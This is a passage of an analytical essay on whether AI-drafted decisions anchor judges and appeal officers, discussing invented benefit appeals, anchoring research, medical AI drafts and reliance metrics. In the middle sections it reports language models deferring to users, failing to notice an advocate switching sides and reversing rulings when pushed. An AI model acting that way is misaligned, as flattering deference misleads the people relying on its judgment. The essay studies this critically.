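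Expertise does not help much in telling the explanations apart. A judge who has sentenced hundreds of burglars has a narrower range of defensible terms, so she should adjust further before stopping. She also has less need for hints and a steadier idea of what 20 months represents. Selective recall is the exception, because an experienced judge can think of more facts on both sides, including more that fit the anchor. Three of the four explanations therefore predict that experience protects somewhat against anchoring, and the slight advantage of professionals in the meta-analysis is compatible with all of them.

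Bystranowski and colleagues suspect that each theory explains only some cases of anchoring, and the researchers on The Volokh Conspiracy think several causes may operate together. That seems the most reasonable view for now. It means a court cannot choose a remedy by deciding which theory is right, so it has to test whether the remedy works on its own judges.

### From short vignettes to a case file

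Almost all of this evidence comes from people who read a brief description and then gave a number. Bystranowski and colleagues classed written materials as short if they were under 1,000 words and as rich if they were longer, but even rich materials are usually far less than 310 pages of medical notes and a hearing. The pooled results do not show that anchoring weakens as the case becomes more realistic. In studies with a control group, the effect was somewhat smaller for rich materials (0.43) than for short ones (0.55), but this difference disappeared in studies that compared two anchors. The few control-group studies that used audio or video recordings of a trial found the largest effects of all.

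The participants also knew that nobody would go to prison or lose a benefit because of their answer. Shari Diamond and colleagues (2011) studied videotapes of real American juries deliberating and concluded that experiments had overstated the danger from the amounts lawyers request, because real jurors were more sceptical of a plaintiff's demand than mock jurors usually are. This finding may not carry over to judges, who mostly decide alone or in small panels, where fewer people can object. The Maryland sentences suggest that wrong numbers also affect judges in court.

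The numbers in the experiments came from dice, a television show or a party with something to gain. A figure in an AI draft comes from a system that has processed the file, and if that system is reasonably accurate, the figure will usually be closer to the right answer than a dice roll. A member who moves from 65 towards 45 may therefore be partly right to do so, which means the effect of 0.58 can't serve as a measure of the bias a draft would cause.

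Bystranowski and colleagues also included only studies in which participants chose an amount of money or a length of time. Many legal decisions involve no number. An official deciding whether an asylum seeker is telling the truth, for example, has no number to adjust, so these experiments offer little guidance on what happens when a draft proposes "not credible".

Finally, most participants saw only one or two numbers, but a real file contains many. The tribunal member in Mrs Dekker's case has already seen the agency's 35% before she reads a draft that proposes 45%, and Mrs Dekker's lawyer may have asked for 80%. In studies with a control group, a second number reduced the main number's effect from 0.63 to 0.40. In studies that compared a high and a low anchor, the effect was larger when a second number was present, though the difference could be due to chance. Nobody has established which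 of several numbers in a file a judge will anchor on, or whether the draft's figure would replace the agency's as the anchor or influence the judge alongside it.

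## What a written draft adds to a number

A written draft can change a decision even when it contains no number, because it gives the reader a selection of facts, a question, an argument and a finished text along with the outcome. A hypothetical appeal shows how each can matter.

A benefits agency has stopped Mr Yilmaz's unemployment benefit for three months because he missed two appointments with his job adviser, on 4 and 18 March. This is the agency's penalty for missing two appointments without good cause, while missing one leads only to a warning. In a half-page handwritten appeal, Mr Yilmaz writes that his daughter was in hospital and that he had phoned. The appeal officer, who can overturn the sanction, receives an 84-page file and a two-page AI draft that refuses the appeal.

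Mr Yilmaz should win. Page 14 is a log of his phone call on 3 March. Page 37 is a hospital letter showing that his daughter was in hospital from 2 to 9 March, which covers the first appointment. Page 52 is a change-of-address form that the agency received on 10 March, and page 55 is the invitation to the second appointment, which the agency posted to his old address on 11 March. Every fact in the draft is true, but its outcome is wrong, so it counts as a wrong-draft case.

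### The facts in the draft

The draft opens with a short account in which Mr Yilmaz missed both appointments after the agency had invited him to each in writing. The officer is conscientious and confirms each sentence against the adviser's attendance record and the two invitations. She doesn't find the phone call on page 14, because nothing in the draft gives her a reason to look for it.

Checking each sentence of the draft against the file exposes false statements but not omissions. If the officer had received only the prediction "refuse", she would probably have come across page 14 while gathering the facts herself.

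The selection can also help her. An officer with forty appeals waiting may never reach page 37 on her own, and a good draft would mention it in the first paragraph. But she can't tell a good selection from a bad one by reading the draft.

### The question the draft answers

The next part of the draft is about whether Mr Yilmaz had good cause for missing his appointments. This question leads the officer to search the file for excuses and proof of them, even though it sounds neutral and he raises it in his own letter. She looks at the invitation on page 55 without comparing its address with the one on the form three pages earlier, because she is asking why he stayed away, not whether he knew about the appointment.

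In *The Tool Followed My Instructions. My Clerk Understood the Assignment*, Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, describes loading a new case into a legal AI tool that draws on a database of real rulings. He asked for a neutral bench memo, a document that prepares a judge for a case. He instructed the tool to verify the parties' citations, research the law, summarise the record and build a timeline before writing anything, and not to recommend a result. The memo was organised, careful and free of obvious inventions. His law clerk then told him she thought the matter was moot, meaning that a ruling could no longer make a practical difference, and she was right.

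Schlegel's memo proposed no outcome, so it gave him no answer to anchor on. It could still lead him to work through questions that no longer needed answering. He explains that the tool was not addressing whether the case was moot. He accepts that adding a step to check for mootness may help next time, but his clerk had not needed to be told to check.

This single anecdote shows that a memo can be accurate and neutral and still omit the question that decides the case. It doesn't establish that the memo caused Schlegel to miss anything. He might have overlooked the problem without the memo, or found it later when he read the record. Law clerks also write memos that miss things.

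Language models may also fail to object when a lawyer's position stops making sense. Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Facts & Fictions*, had models play US Supreme Court justices questioning an advocate. Most models broadly covered more than 60% of the legal issues that the real justices raised, and human evaluators, including law students, found the questions very realistic. But when the advocate switched to the opponent's side halfway through, the models noticed less than 10% of the time. The researchers link this to training on human preferences, which tends to discourage disagreement with the user. A model drafting a decision is not in conversation with an advocate, so the 10% figure doesn't apply directly, but it is a reason not to assume that a model will question a party's account of what the case is about.

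### The reasons and the check they invite

The draft's main reason for refusing is that there is no evidence that Mr Yilmaz's daughter was in hospital on 18 March. This is precise and easy to check. The officer turns to the letter on page 37, sees that the hospital stay ended on 9 March, and concludes that the draft is right. It is right about 18 March, but the letter also excuses his absence on 4 March, which she misses because she is checking only the later date. That leaves at most one missed appointment without good cause, and the sanction for that is a warning.

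A written draft has an effect similar to the one described by the selective-recall explanation of anchoring, except that the draft supplies the supporting facts, so the officer doesn't have to think of them herself. She also relies on the draft's written reasons to check it, so those reasons determine what she checks.

The review *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes a study in which physicians were more likely to accept a correct suggested diagnosis than to reject an incorrect one. A legal draft is much longer than a diagnosis, though, and its pages of reasons could make a wrong suggestion either easier to catch or more convincing.

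### Missing alternatives and the cost of disagreeing

The draft ends by refusing the appeal, so the officer asks herself whether to sign it. She could also allow the appeal, replace the sanction with a warning, or ask the agency about the address, but the draft doesn't present these options.

Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, calls this the "First Draft Trap". He argues that a lawyer who starts from an AI draft has let the machine set the direction, and that editing, however rigorous, "is not the same as thinking". Martin runs LawDroid, a legal AI company, so he is not hostile to the technology. But his psychological evidence is the rigged-wheel experiment, which involved numbers, so it can't show that a written draft prevents lawyers from seeing other ways to argue a case.

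Suppose a colleague now tells the officer about the phone call. She can refuse the appeal with one click, but to allow it she has to write two pages herself and explain why the draft's reasons are wrong. With a bare prediction, she would have to write the reasons whatever she decided, so disagreeing would take little extra work. Near the end of the working day, she adds a sentence to the draft, "The appellant's telephone call of 3 March does not alter this conclusion", and signs the refusal.

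Once an officer adopts an AI draft, the decision looks more carefully considered than the draft did, though she may not believe what it says. Even someone immune to anchoring would feel pressure to accept the draft, because accepting takes one click and writing a different decision takes an hour. That pressure grows with the number of appeals on her desk.

### Judicial perception

Iris van Domselaar and Isabella Banks, of the University of Amsterdam, argue that AI tools may also affect what a judge notices. Legal Theory Blog's *van Domselaar & Banks on Loss of Judicial Sight* (2026) reproduces the abstract of their article, which defines judicial perception as the capacity to register and value the salient facts of a case. In their view, the debate about AI in courts has focused on judges' discretion, their freedom to choose between outcomes. They consider perception arguably more fundamental,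 and a judge does have to notice a fact before she can give it weight.

An officer who read Mr Yilmaz's file herself might find it odd that he phoned the day before one appointment but missed the next without getting in touch. She might then wonder whether he knew about the later one, which could lead her to the old address. The draft describes both events as "missed appointments", which hides the difference between them.

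Van Domselaar and Banks argue from three hypothetical situations, each with a different AI tool. They consider how the tools might improve judges' perception, but conclude that the tools are more likely to draw judges' attention away from the particulars of a case, distort what they see or entrench existing bias. If this happened across the judiciary, they expect that judges would lose skill, the public would see procedures as less fair, and the law would lose some of its ethical meaning.

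This argument is philosophical, not empirical. Hypothetical cases can show how a judge might come to see less, but only observations of real judges can show that this is more likely than the opposite. The argument also starts from an unusual view of judging. Van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, shares the concern but acknowledges that approaches centred on perception are in the minority.

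Some judges expect the opposite. Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Invisible Judgments*, argues that AI can help judges see what they have never seen before, provided courts rethink how they work instead of just doing the same tasks faster. Researchers could help settle the disagreement by giving some judges a file and others the same file with an AI draft, then asking both groups which details stood out.

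### Doctors and AI-drafted messages

Some of the closest measurements of what professionals do with AI drafts come from medicine. Some hospitals use a language model to draft replies to the questions patients send their doctors through online portals. A doctor then edits the draft, deletes it or sends it as it is.

In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, Shan Chen and colleagues (2024) compared the replies six cancer doctors wrote to simulated patient messages with and without an AI draft. The doctors' own replies were typically 34 words long, while the AI drafts were 169 words long before editing and 160 after. The content of the edited replies was also closer to the drafts than to what doctors wrote unaided. The reply a patient received therefore depended heavily on whether the doctor started from a draft. The edited replies were not necessarily worse,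 since a longer answer may be more helpful.

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors AI drafts in a simulation and planted mistakes in four of the drafts. Most of the doctors missed each mistake, and they sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) describes the dilemma this creates for hospitals. Rewriting much of a draft adds to doctors' workload, but any poor parts they leave unedited reach the patient. *Editing with AI* (2025) compared doctors writing from scratch, correcting a draft by hand and telling the model what to correct. It also reports occasional factual errors and a risk of automation bias, though the doctors found the AI answers generally accurate and complete.

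Doctors seem to follow AI drafts much less in real clinics. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In the live pilots, doctors used few of the drafts, and nearly all the drafts needed editing. One of the larger pilots, by Tai-Seale and colleagues, examined 10,679 replies and compared 52 physicians who received drafts with 70 who did not. According to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*, access to drafts increased the time physicians spent reading, did not change the time they spent replying and made their replies longer. When editing the drafts, physicians changed the substance and kept the pleasantries.

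In one example from the pilot's report, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, a physician kept the draft's first paragraph and added details about the patient to the second. Another physician received a 103-word draft about a sore elbow and sent a 59-word reply.

Doctors also edit heavily when AI software listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that they often corrected names, doses and details of tests. In a survey of British general practitioners, *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of the 141 current users reported finding errors in 10 to 30% of the documentation. Nearly all of the documentation was corrected by 41% of users, while 16% corrected a tenth or less. The survey can't show how many errors remained, because doctors can only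 report the ones they find.

The different settings explain some of the apparent contradiction between these results. In a live pilot, doctors can ignore drafts they dislike, so the low rate of use partly reflects doctors screening out poor drafts. They may also know the patient. A doctor who has just prescribed 20 milligrams notices when the draft note has 200 because she remembers the prescription. In a simulation, doctors know only what is on the screen.

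An appeal officer who reads the draft before the file is closer to the doctor in the simulation, because she has never met Mr Yilmaz and the draft may be her first account of his case. A tribunal member who has already held a hearing is closer to the doctor who was in the room. The medical findings suggest that a reader's prior knowledge of the case matters a great deal, though none of these studies isolated its effect.

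The percentages themselves don't transfer to law. A reply to a patient is short, and a doctor can rewrite it in a few minutes, so disagreeing with a draft takes her less work than it would take the officer. The patient can also write back if the answer makes no sense. But the officer signs a formal decision that a court may later examine, which could make her more careful than a doctor answering a patient's message.

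### Writing with an opinionated assistant

A reader who works from a draft may also come to agree with it. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text favouring one side. These people were more likely to argue for that side in their posts, and a survey afterwards found that their opinions had shifted towards it too.

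That second result suggests that accepting suggested sentences can affect what the writer thinks, so a judge who leaves the wording to a machine may not be keeping the decision entirely for herself. But the participants were giving an opinion on a broad question, with no file to check and no duty to be impartial. Some may also have changed their minds because the assistant suggested a good argument they hadn't considered, which would be persuasion rather than anchoring. The assistant also offered phrases during writing, while the officer receives a finished text. The experiment is a reason to test the effect on legal decision-makers, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be for them.

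### The Advocate General

Courts used influential drafts long before AI. At the EU Court of Justice, an Advocate General, a member of the court who does not decide the case, often publishes a non-binding opinion proposing how the judges should rule. Like a draft decision, the opinion contains both an outcome and the reasons for it, though it is longer and more carefully argued than most AI drafts.

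Carlos Arrebola, Ana Júlia Maurício and Héctor Jiménez Portilla (2016) studied 285 cases in which someone had asked the court to annul an EU act. They estimated that the court was about 67% more likely to annul all or part of the act when the Advocate General had advised annulment.

This could mean that the opinions are highly influential, or that the Advocate General and the judges read the same law and arguments and both got the answer right. If an act is plainly unlawful, the Advocate General will recommend annulment and the court will annul it, even if no judge reads the opinion. Statistical controls for the type of case can remove some of this overlap, but they can't account for how strong the legal arguments were. Similar wording in the opinion and the judgment would also be ambiguous, since both may borrow from the parties' submissions.

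The Maryland sentencing study avoided this problem by using miscalculated guidelines, but legal opinions rarely contain errors that can be used this way. A court could better measure the influence of AI drafts by randomly choosing which judges receive one.

The same caution applies when a tribunal reports that its members accept 90% of AI drafts. That figure might reflect excellent drafts, inattentive members or a caseload of easy appeals.

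### What can tilt the draft itself

Several recent experiments suggest that the direction of a draft's influence can depend on the order of the documents and the skill of the people who wrote them, as well as on the merits of the case. This makes the draft's influence matter more than it would if only the merits determined its direction.

In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, to rate the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10 in six simplified Polish criminal cases. Each case had one part suggesting guilt and another suggesting innocence, and the researchers reversed the order of the two. They ran 720 trials per model with the standard instructions and compared the ratings with those of Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople from an earlier study.

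Guilt ratings were higher when the incriminating evidence came last. In trials with a single rating at the end, the average rose from 3.54 to 4.77 for GPT-4o, from 4.54 to 5.38 for the human participants, and only from 4.79 to 5.02 for GPT-5.2. The order of evidence affected GPT-5.2 much less than the older GPT-4o and, on these averages, less than it affected people. A shift of about a quarter of a point would rarely change the outcome of a clear case, but it might change a close one.

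Asking for an extra rating halfway through increased GPT-5.2's gap to 0.6 points. Better instructions didn't reliably reduce the effect of order. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its judgment with specific elements of the case increased the effect by about 0.4 points. This is a concern for drafting, where the model has to give reasons. However, the models in this experiment returned only a number, and a model that writes out a full analysis might behave differently.

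The skill of the advocates had a clearer effect. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland that had divided the real judges. Four language models of differing ability wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model set-ups acted as the judge. Each advocate's side was chosen at random, so a judge that ignored the quality of the advocacy should have ruled for each advocate about half the time.

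Stronger advocates won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge model. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. With the large commercial models as judges, the range was about 66% to 79%.

A court should want some of this, since a better advocate may raise a legal point that the other missed. Suttle and Lillis tested this by giving one copy of an advocate model the arguments from the real case and having it argue against a copy without them. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, but the differences were small. So legal content explains some of the advantage, and the way the advocates presented it may explain the rest. The cases were also deliberately hard, and advocacy should matter less in a routine appeal with one right answer.

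Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. The highest figure came from a small model with minimal reasoning, which few courts would choose for drafting. The lowest came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and randomness could explain it. Without any arguments, that model gave its usual answer in 92% of runs at one setting, so two identical runs could disagree up to about 15% of the time. Randomness is a less likely explanation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the winner changed in 18% of trials at a setting where the model had given its usual answer 97% of the time.

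In experiments that the law professor Eric Posner described in a lecture, human judges were slightly influenced by how sympathetic a war crimes defendant was, but AI models were not. The models also applied the rules on which country's or state's law governs a dispute more consistently than the judges did, according to UChicago News' *How do AI 'judges' compare to human ones?*. Posner didn't consider this a clear advantage, since law students also apply rules rigidly and few people would want them as judges.

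Mr Yilmaz submitted half a page of handwriting, while the agency's submission was typed. If the drafting model favours the better-argued side, the draft may lean towards refusal before the officer reads anything. She could not tell this from the text, because a draft swayed by better advocacy can look as balanced as one that followed the stronger case.

Asking the system to reconsider may not help her either. Suttle and Lillis also had models decide a case without arguments and then answered each decision with an argument for the opposite side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed its decision in 55% or 66% of trials, depending on the setting, and GPT-5.1 did so in 6% or 11%. When Claude received the same kind of argument without its own earlier answer, it departed from that answer in only 11% or 18% of trials. An officer who objects to a refusal may therefore get a fluent draft allowing the appeal,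 and whether she does may depend more on the model than on what page 37 says.

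## Telling anchoring apart from justified reliance

In the invented case of Mrs Dekker, a draft proposing 45% moved the tribunal member from 65% to 55%, and seven of those ten points were anchoring. In a real case, nobody can see such a split. An observer sees only the final figure, or only that the member signed the draft. A member who signed may have reached 45% from the file on her own, learned something from the draft, trusted it because it is usually right, or never opened the file.

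Researchers have several ways to measure how much a figure or a draft influenced people, but showing that the influence was excessive takes a further step.

### Measures of influence

The weight of advice is the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person then moves:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

For the tribunal member, the weight is (55 − 65) / (45 − 65), or 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the draft, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted its figure. The formula needs a first estimate, so it can't be used for a member who read the draft before the file. It also fails when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero.

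If both estimates are right on average and their errors are independent, the standard formula for the most accurate blend gives the draft a weight of s² / (s² + d²), where s is the typical size of the member's error and d is the typical size of the draft's. If the two are equally accurate, the weight is 0.5, and the member was right to move from 65 to 55. If the draft's errors are typically half the size of hers, the weight is 0.8 and she should have moved to 49. If they are twice the size of hers, the weight is 0.2 and she should have stopped at 61. An observer who sees only the move from 65 to 55 can't tell which of these cases applies.

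Researchers sometimes call reliance on advice anchoring without checking whether it was justified. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, reports an average weight on advice of 0.51 and describes this as a moderate degree of anchoring. But a sensible person would also give about half the weight to an adviser as good as herself. The average could also be about 0.5 if half the people adopted the advice completely and the rest ignored it.

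The *anchoring index* compares groups, so nobody has to give a first estimate. One group sees a high anchor and another a low one:

anchoring index = (answer of high group − answer of low group) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The answers used in the index are group averages or medians. In one experiment, lawyers rolled dice loaded to show either 3 or 9 before sentencing a shoplifter. Daniel Kahneman, in a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotosaurus, gives average sentences of 5 months after a 3 and 8 months after a 9. The index is (8 − 5) / (9 − 3), or 0.5. If Kahneman rounded the averages to whole months, the true index could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

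Dice rolls carry no information about shoplifters, so all of that 0.5 is anchoring. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reports that the people who rolled the dice were junior lawyers with some courtroom experience, not the seasoned judges Kahneman describes, although practising judges and prosecutors also followed a random number in a companion experiment. Of the junior lawyers, 79% said the number was irrelevant to their sentence, so asking people whether a draft influenced them is a poor way to find out. Confidence doesn't reveal bias reliably either, since experienced judges in this line of research felt more certain than junior lawyers about judgments that were just as biased.

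When one group saw no anchor, its answer can replace both the second anchor and the second group's answer in the index. For the award on the court TV show in the study by Rachlinski and colleagues, this gives (50,000 − 6,250) / (415,300 − 6,250), or 0.11. The $415,300 figure multiplied the median award by eight but moved it only a ninth of the way to that figure. The index for the $75,000 motion is 0.31 using average awards and 0.13 using medians, so a single "anchoring index" means little unless the researchers also say how they calculated it.

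Many legal decisions have only two outcomes, such as allowing or refusing an appeal. The measure is then the difference between two probabilities:

P(grant | draft grants) − P(grant | draft refuses)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose 200 officers decide Mr Yilmaz's appeal, and a coin toss determines which draft each receives. If 80% allow the appeal after a draft that allows it and 45% after a draft that refuses it, the effect is 0.35. The coin toss is essential because in ordinary records, as with the Advocate General's opinions, drafts and decisions may agree because both are right. The effect still combines the draft's influence on officers persuaded by a good argument with its influence on those who followed it to finish sooner.

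### Who is right when judge and draft disagree

To tell whether people follow a draft too much, we need to know how often they should follow it. Suppose a judge working alone decides 80% of appeals correctly, the draft is right in 90%, and their errors are independent, so the judge is no more likely to err where the draft is wrong than anywhere else. Each appeal has only two possible outcomes, so when the judge and the draft disagree, exactly one of them is right.

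The draft is right and the judge wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases, and the reverse is true in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. They therefore disagree in 26% of cases, and the draft is right in 18/26, or 69%, of those.

A judge who knows these numbers and has no other clue should follow the draft every time, which would make her right in 69% of disagreements. If she instead followed it in a random 69% of disagreements, she would be right in only 57%. Anyone who counted agreement as anchoring would call the judge who always follows the draft completely anchored, even though she is using the best strategy available to her.

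Real judges do have other clues, such as a letter on page 212, and much depends on how well they use them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly, so over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice. By that definition, the ideal judge over-relies whenever she follows a wrong draft, even though following it was her best choice.

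Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, avoid this problem by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. They look only at cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's, because the other cases don't show how much she relies on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies the same restriction. Guo and colleagues then divide a person's losses into *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

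Suppose two judges each follow the draft in 180 of the 260 disagreements that arise in 1,000 appeals. One follows it in exactly the 180 disagreements where the draft is right and makes 980 correct decisions. The other chooses her 180 at random and makes about 869, fewer than the 900 she would get by signing every draft. Because they rely on the draft equally often, the whole gap between them is discrimination loss.

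Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which online participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their scores very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling them to trust it less would have done little to improve their scores.

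### Shared errors and a draft read first

The 69% assumes that judges and drafts err independently, but they may well make the same mistakes. For example, a well-written submission from the agency might mislead both. Suppose the judge is still right in 80% of 1,000 cases and the draft in 90%, but the judge is also wrong in 90 of the 100 cases the draft gets wrong, instead of the 20 expected if errors were independent. They then disagree in only 120 cases, and the draft is right in 110 of them, or 92%.

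Siding with the draft when it disagrees with the judge looks safer than before, but the danger has moved to the cases where they agree. With independent errors, both are wrong in 20 of the 740 cases in which they agree (under 3%), compared with 90 of 880 (10%) when errors are shared. A court that treats agreement between judge and draft as a double check would greatly overestimate the protection it provides.

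Reading the draft first causes a similar problem in a different way. If errors are again independent, but the judge adopts the draft's answer in half of the 260 cases in which she would have disagreed, regardless of which was right, she and the draft now agree in 870 cases and are both wrong in 60 of those, about 7%. The judge will feel that the draft has confirmed her view, although her view came from the draft. She also can't apply the 69%, since she no longer knows in which cases she would have disagreed.

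The 90% is also an average. Drafts might be right in 99% of routine appeals and 60% of unusual ones, and I expect most disagreements to arise in the unusual ones. A judge who has found a specific page that a draft overlooks shouldn't defer to that draft because other drafts were right in routine appeals.

### One thousand appeals

In another invented example, an agency handles 1,000 appeals with AI drafts, and 100 of the drafts are wrong. Without drafts, its officers decide 80% of appeals correctly, whether or not the draft would have been right. With drafts, they decide correctly in 97% of the cases where the draft is right and 40% of the cases where it is wrong.

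| | Correct without drafts | Correct with drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 900 cases with a right draft | 720 | 873 |
| 100 wrong-draft cases | 80 | 40 |
| All 1,000 cases | 800 (80%) | 913 (91.3%) |

The bottom row shows that officers do far better than before, and slightly better than if they had signed every draft. An agency that looks only at that row would miss that correct decisions halved among the people with a wrong draft. At least 40 of these people got a wrong decision but would have got a correct one without the AI.

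Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends partly on who they are. If the drafting model favours the better-argued side, many of them will be people like Mr Yilmaz, to whom the 91.3% will be little comfort.

However, the fall from 80 to 40 doesn't prove anchoring. Officers who had no way to tell good drafts from bad ones, and sensibly followed them all, would get every wrong-draft case wrong and still be right in 90% of cases overall. Results for wrong-draft cases show how much harm the drafts do in those cases, but not whether the officers reasoned badly.

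### Agreement as a measure of anchoring

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, used agreement with an AI as their measure of anchoring, and they based it on a mathematical model. In their model, a person choosing between two answers combines the evidence, the AI's output and her prior belief. For an appeal it looks like this:

odds of granting = (evidence)^α × (AI output)^β × (prior belief)^γ

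The ratio in each bracket measures how strongly that source favours granting over refusing. A rational person gives each source its proper weight, so all the exponents are 1. Anchoring means β is above 1, and confirmation bias means γ is above 1. The higher β is, the more likely the person is to agree with the AI, so Rastogi and colleagues treat the rate of agreement as a measure of anchoring. They add that this works only for tasks in which people have some reason to disagree.

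A single agreement with a draft is little evidence of anchoring. For example, an officer starts with no leaning either way, and the file favours granting an appeal by 3 to 1. The draft refuses, and since such drafts are right 90% of the time, that favours refusing by 9 to 1. If she gives the draft the right weight (β = 1), her odds of granting are 3 × 1/9, or 1 to 3, and she refuses. If she gives it too much weight (β = 2), they are 3 × 1/81, or 1 to 27, and she also refuses. If the file favoured granting by 20 to 1, she would grant the appeal with β at 1 and refuse it with β at 2. To recognise anchoring from her decision, a researcher would have to know how strong she found the evidence and how accurate she believed the draft to be.

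In the first of their two experiments, 47 online workers in the United States used ten facts, such as absences and past failures, to predict whether a student would pass a class. They first practised on 15 students and learned the correct answers. Then they judged 36 more while seeing a simple statistical model's predictions, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student. In eight of these cases, the researchers had reversed the model's correct prediction to see whether people would notice.

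Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that extra time reduces anchoring, but their estimate of the effect is imprecise, with a margin of error from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per extra second.

The second experiment, with 479 people, was better designed because one group made predictions without the AI. The researchers also withheld three useful facts from the model, including weekly study hours, so that participants had information it lacked. Of the groups that saw AI predictions, one had about 18 seconds per case, and another had 10 or 25 seconds at random. A third had 25 seconds when the model's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. A fourth had the same times as the third and also saw whether the confidence was low or high.

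Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, including the one without AI. But when the model was wrong and its confidence was low, people working alone were right in 61.8% of cases, compared with 36% to 38% in the first three AI groups and 43.8% in the group that saw the model's confidence.

Extra time alone did very little in these cases. The group with 25 seconds was right 37.5% of the time, and the group with 18 seconds was right 36.4% of the time. Seeing the model's low confidence may have helped more than the extra time did, but no group saw the confidence without also getting the adjusted times, so the two effects can't be separated. The weak effect of time fits the earlier null result from Röseler and colleagues.

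### Collins's objection

Collins (2025) argues in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* that these participants may have been behaving reasonably. The researchers had told them that the model was 85% accurate and had picked practice cases that matched that figure. In the tests, however, the predictions were right only 58.3% of the time in the first experiment, partly because of the reversals, and about 60% of the time in the second. Collins is reluctant to call people biased for believing information that the experimenters designed to mislead them.

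He also points out that the researchers could observe only disagreement. Someone who starts from the AI's answer and adjusts too little looks the same as someone who defers to it unless she sees a clear reason not to. When the model was right, the AI groups did better than the people working alone. Across the groups, whatever made people follow fewer wrong predictions also made them follow fewer right ones.

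The researchers' own formula supports Collins. A prediction from a model that is 85% accurate should move the odds by 0.85 / 0.15, or 5.7 to 1. A prediction that is right 58.3% of the time should move them by only 1.4 to 1. Someone in the first experiment who trusted the researchers and reasoned flawlessly would therefore have a β of about 5 when measured against the true accuracy, and would be classed as severely anchored.

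I think he goes too far in two places. He argues that people could have avoided the loss on wrong predictions only by ignoring the AI completely in those cases, and that expecting this would be unreasonable. But they could have distinguished wrong predictions from right ones better than they did. They had three facts that the model lacked, and the group that saw the model's confidence avoided some of the loss without becoming less accurate overall.

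Collins also concludes that people usually anchor on AI advice too weakly. He cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 studies, in which people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. They may have ignored good advice, or they may have followed the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues note that several experiments traced most of the loss to accepting wrong recommendations. Either way, the finding is little evidence about contested appeals, where nobody has shown that AI drafts are more accurate than judges.

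Collins is right on the main point. The experiments show that AI predictions changed people's answers and did harm when they were wrong, but not that people gave them more weight than they seemed to deserve. They also don't rule out anchoring, since a person can have good reason to trust a model and still trust it too much. Either way, they are only indirect evidence about courts, because the participants were online workers who spent less than half a minute on a one-word prediction, with no written reasons to read and nobody's benefit at stake.

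### An experiment with legal drafts

To isolate anchoring, researchers would have to give everyone the same information and vary only the anchor. They could ask tribunal members to decide Mrs Dekker's appeal from the full file and a two-page text with the main facts and comparable rulings. The text would end without a figure for some members and with 45% or 80% for others, and the researchers would truthfully tell those others that the figure had been picked at random. If the members who saw 45% settled on 58% on average, and those who saw 80% settled on 65%, the anchoring index would be 7 / 35, or 0.2. Because the figures were random, none of the 7-point difference could be justified reliance.

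A figure that people know is random may influence them less than one they believe. Further groups should therefore see the system's real figure and an honest statement of how accurate it has been in similar cases. Their shift toward that figure would include justified reliance. Researchers could compare the shift with the best weight to give advice of that accuracy, if they also measured how accurate members are on their own.

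Appeals that can only succeed or fail are harder to study, because a draft's reasons change with its outcome. One solution is to give one group of officers the same memo, with the arguments for both sides in Mr Yilmaz's case, and randomize only the last line, which proposes to allow or refuse the appeal. A second group would get an ordinary one-sided draft, with its outcome also randomized. If the last line alone had an effect of 0.10 and the full draft 0.35, most of the draft's influence would come from its arguments, its selection of facts and the work it saves. A log of the pages each officer opened would help distinguish anchoring from automation bias.

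Such an experiment needs many participants. If about half of the appeals succeed, researchers need nearly 400 decisions in each group to reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points. A hundred judges deciding eight different cases each would provide 800 decisions, enough for two groups at best. The effective number would be somewhat smaller because one judge's decisions tend to resemble each other.

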